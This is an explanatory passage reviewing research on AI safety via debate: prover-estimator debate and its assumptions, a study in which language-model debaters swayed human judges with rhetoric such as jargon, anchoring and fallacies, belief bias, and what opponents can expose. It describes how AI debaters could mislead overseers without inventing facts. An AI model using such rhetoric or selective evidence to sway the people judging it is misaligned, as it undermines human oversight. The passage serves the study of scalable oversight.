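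In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) keep the narrowing, but Bob now only has to say how likely each premise is to be true, instead of finding the false one.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and supports her answer with a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and therefore for each subclaim.
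3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. She then supports or attacks it with smaller subclaims.
4. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

At the last step, Alice's reward is *s*(*v* − *p*), where *p* is Bob's probability for the claim and *v* is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The value of *s* is +1 if Alice said that Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Earlier rounds, which have less weight, use a similar formula that compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts.

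Suppose one of Alice's four premises is false, and all four are simple enough for a person to judge. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 75% likely to be true. His estimates imply that her conclusion is false, although he can't say which premise is false. If Alice can't tell either, she can only pick a premise at random and say that 75% is too low. She gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, so her average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

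Now suppose all four premises are true and Alice knows it, but Bob gives the same estimates. She can pick any premise, say 75% is too low, and gain 0.25 every time. The judge might not be able to tell the two arguments apart by reading them, but over many debates the honest Alice earns more.

The guarantee depends on *d*, the depth of the debate, and *ρ*, a measure of how fragile Alice's argument is. An honest Alice whose argument meets certain conditions gets an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to at most *a*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) plus a small error, where *a* is the share of questions she answers correctly. An Alice who answers 60% of questions correctly can therefore be limited to about 60% of the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice, so training her to increase her reward should push her towards true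 answers. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but not vastly more.

The important condition concerns the argument's fragility, *ρ*. If each subclaim has at most a small probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies favour a drug, when two-thirds of them do, say eight of 12. Overturning two of the eight at random would remove the majority. Each of the eight then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. For an argument that fails if any one of 12 steps is wrong, *ρ* is 12.

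Fragile arguments take a lot of computation to judge. Alice's 1,024 premises come from repeated halving, with *ρ* equal to 2 at each step, so after ten rounds her guaranteed reward is only 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. Bob's error has to be smaller than that, and his computation grows with the square of the precision he needs. The guarantee then saves no computation compared with checking the whole argument.

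It also depends on other assumptions:

- **Alice knows her own argument.** To be sure of winning with a true answer, she must be able to answer every subquestion her argument raises.
- **Each step has few subclaims.** The computation Bob needs contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a step. This is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten.
- **A person can judge the final claim.** The mathematics treats this person's verdict as the truth.

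Alice may lose with a true answer if she doesn't know her own argument or can find only fragile ones, but Bob can still beat her false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. Their work is theoretical, and in July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. For drug trials, the most serious limit is that a person must judge the final claim. The protocol can help when a false premise is hidden among many checkable ones, but the judge still cannot check a claim about an unpublished trial.

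### Rhetoric without invented facts

All of this assumes that a judge who can assess the final claim will assess it correctly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can move judges when the debaters offer no false facts. Language models debated who had committed the crime in a detective story, with one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues told both to stick to the facts of the story but let them choose which to stress.

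The study used 68 written debates about four stories. Four of the debates were ordinary, and in the other 64 one side's arguments were rewritten to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the story, and judged who the culprit was.

| Change to one side's arguments | Shift towards that side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All four combined | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |
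| Longer arguments | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| An early claim meant to anchor the judge | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Technical or legal jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

A shift of 8.6 points would turn an even split among judges into about 59% siding with the manipulated debater. The shift occurred whether that debater was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

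This study is the main evidence against focusing only on premises. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the phrasing of an argument matters even when the evidence is the same. Phrasing should matter little if language models mislead people only through false or selective premises. A premise checker would not have flagged jargon, and telling the debaters not to invent facts evidently didn't stop them from swaying judges.

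The evidence for an effect of fallacies alone is much weaker than the evidence for the combined effect. The interval for fallacies alone includes zero, so they may have had no effect, but it also includes an effect of 18 points. None of the four changes had a significant effect by itself. Making the arguments longer had the largest estimated effect, but the longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not have been purely rhetorical.

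The fallacy condition didn't isolate bad inference either, because its seven types of fallacy included false dilemmas and straw men. A false dilemma often states the false premise that there are only two possibilities, and a straw man misreports what the opponent said. Under the coding rule, both could count as premise faults even though the debater invented nothing about the crime.

Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. Six language models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers used it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on debates that had already swayed at least one model, and the figure might be lower for typical debates.

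The most important limitation is that the opponent never got to answer the manipulated arguments. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's turns but kept the other side's turns from the ordinary debate, which replied to the original arguments. Debate is supposed to work by letting an opponent point out flaws, and this experiment can't show how well judges would do if the opponent pointed out the fallacy.

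The 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it, doing so 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have named the side they had already rejected. Judges who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations, such as motive or opportunity, but this is also only a correlation.

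Liu and colleagues report that judges were more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). However, that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier.

### What judges and debaters already believe

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that belief bias would make debate fail. Bob's best objection may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and then narrowing the dispute won't help. Carro and colleagues tested how far their debates about little-known technologies could correct judges' false beliefs. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, which made them more likely to accept false details about the subject.

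Debate made human judges more accurate and consultancy didn't, but this is not decisive evidence that debate works better. The debate group started ten percentage points below the consultancy group and finished about nine points above it. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups of that size the final gap could easily be due to chance.

Language models gained much less from the same debates:

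| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models had little room to improve, since they were right at least 85% of the time before reading anything. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues told models to hold a false belief about the topic. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. But a model that sticks to an assigned belief may only be following instructions, so this is a poor test of whether debate can change what a model takes to be true.

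When groups of human judges voted after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 43% to 63%, and giving more weight to confident voters raised it to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

The debaters' beliefs may also matter. A debater who believes a false premise isn't lying, so the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute may not apply. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested four models on 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. They treated a position as a model's belief if the model chose it consistently, even when they reworded the question. All four models won more often when they defended the position they had chosen, as judged by another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

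The debaters may have seemed more persuasive when defending their own opinions simply because the judge shared most of those opinions, so this result is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, on debates between different pairs of models, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same position. Its own opinion evidently mattered more than which models were arguing. The quality of the arguments doesn't seem to explain the wins, because another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

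If models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, this could work against the truth. Suppose a model wrongly believes that all ten trials favoured a drug, and it debates a copy of itself. The copy defending the truth would have to argue against its own belief, which would make it less persuasive. Carro and colleagues couldn't measure this because their questions had no right answers.

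### What the opponent adds and what the judge can verify

An opponent needs to add something different for each kind of fault. The table uses the three arguments for the drug that three of ten trials favoured.

| Alice's argument | What Bob can add | What the judge needs to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten trials favoured the drug, so it very probably works | A contrary fact: seven of them didn't | The trial records |
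| Three trials favoured it, so it probably works | The seven omitted trials | The trial records |
| Effective drugs pass safety tests and this one passed, so it is effective | An explanation: useless drugs can pass too | The argument itself |

Bob's contrary fact is also a premise, and the judge cannot check it without the records. A dishonest Bob could invent seven unfavourable trials as easily as Alice could invent seven favourable ones. Debates with certified quotes avoid this problem because neither side can fake the source.

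Omitted evidence may also leave Bob with no false statement to challenge. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together, and the rules required the opponent to dispute one of them. Barnes and Christiano then added the option of disputing whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. With this option, Bob can bring up the other seven trials. He can also attack a bad inference from true premises.

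Adding omitted evidence works well when the judge can trust what each side reveals. Irving and colleagues had two programs, one honest and one dishonest, debate which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. Neither program could misreport a pixel, and the dishonest one had to name its false answer in advance. With six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs took turns choosing the six, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time.

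When a judge can't look anything up, the easiest fault for an opponent to expose is a bad inference. The judge can see that the safety-test argument fails just by imagining a useless drug that passes the test. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge could even check reasoning about unfamiliar mathematical objects by granting the premises and asking whether the conclusion follows. They admit that readers may feel uneasy about this, and that a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

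*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a way to direct the judge's attention to the source of a disagreement. Two models work together to find this source, which may be a premise, an inference or a subquestion, and either model can change its answer. On questions from three expert-level tests, model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. Neither this result nor the proof in the same paper shows much about how the method works when a model is trying to mislead.

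Many bad inferences in ordinary arguments are harder to expose than the one about safety tests. To answer the man who thinks a homeopathic pill cured his cold, Bob has to point out that colds usually clear up within days anyway, which most judges already know. If the illness were rare, Bob's explanation would depend on how often patients recover without treatment, and the judge would need to look that up.
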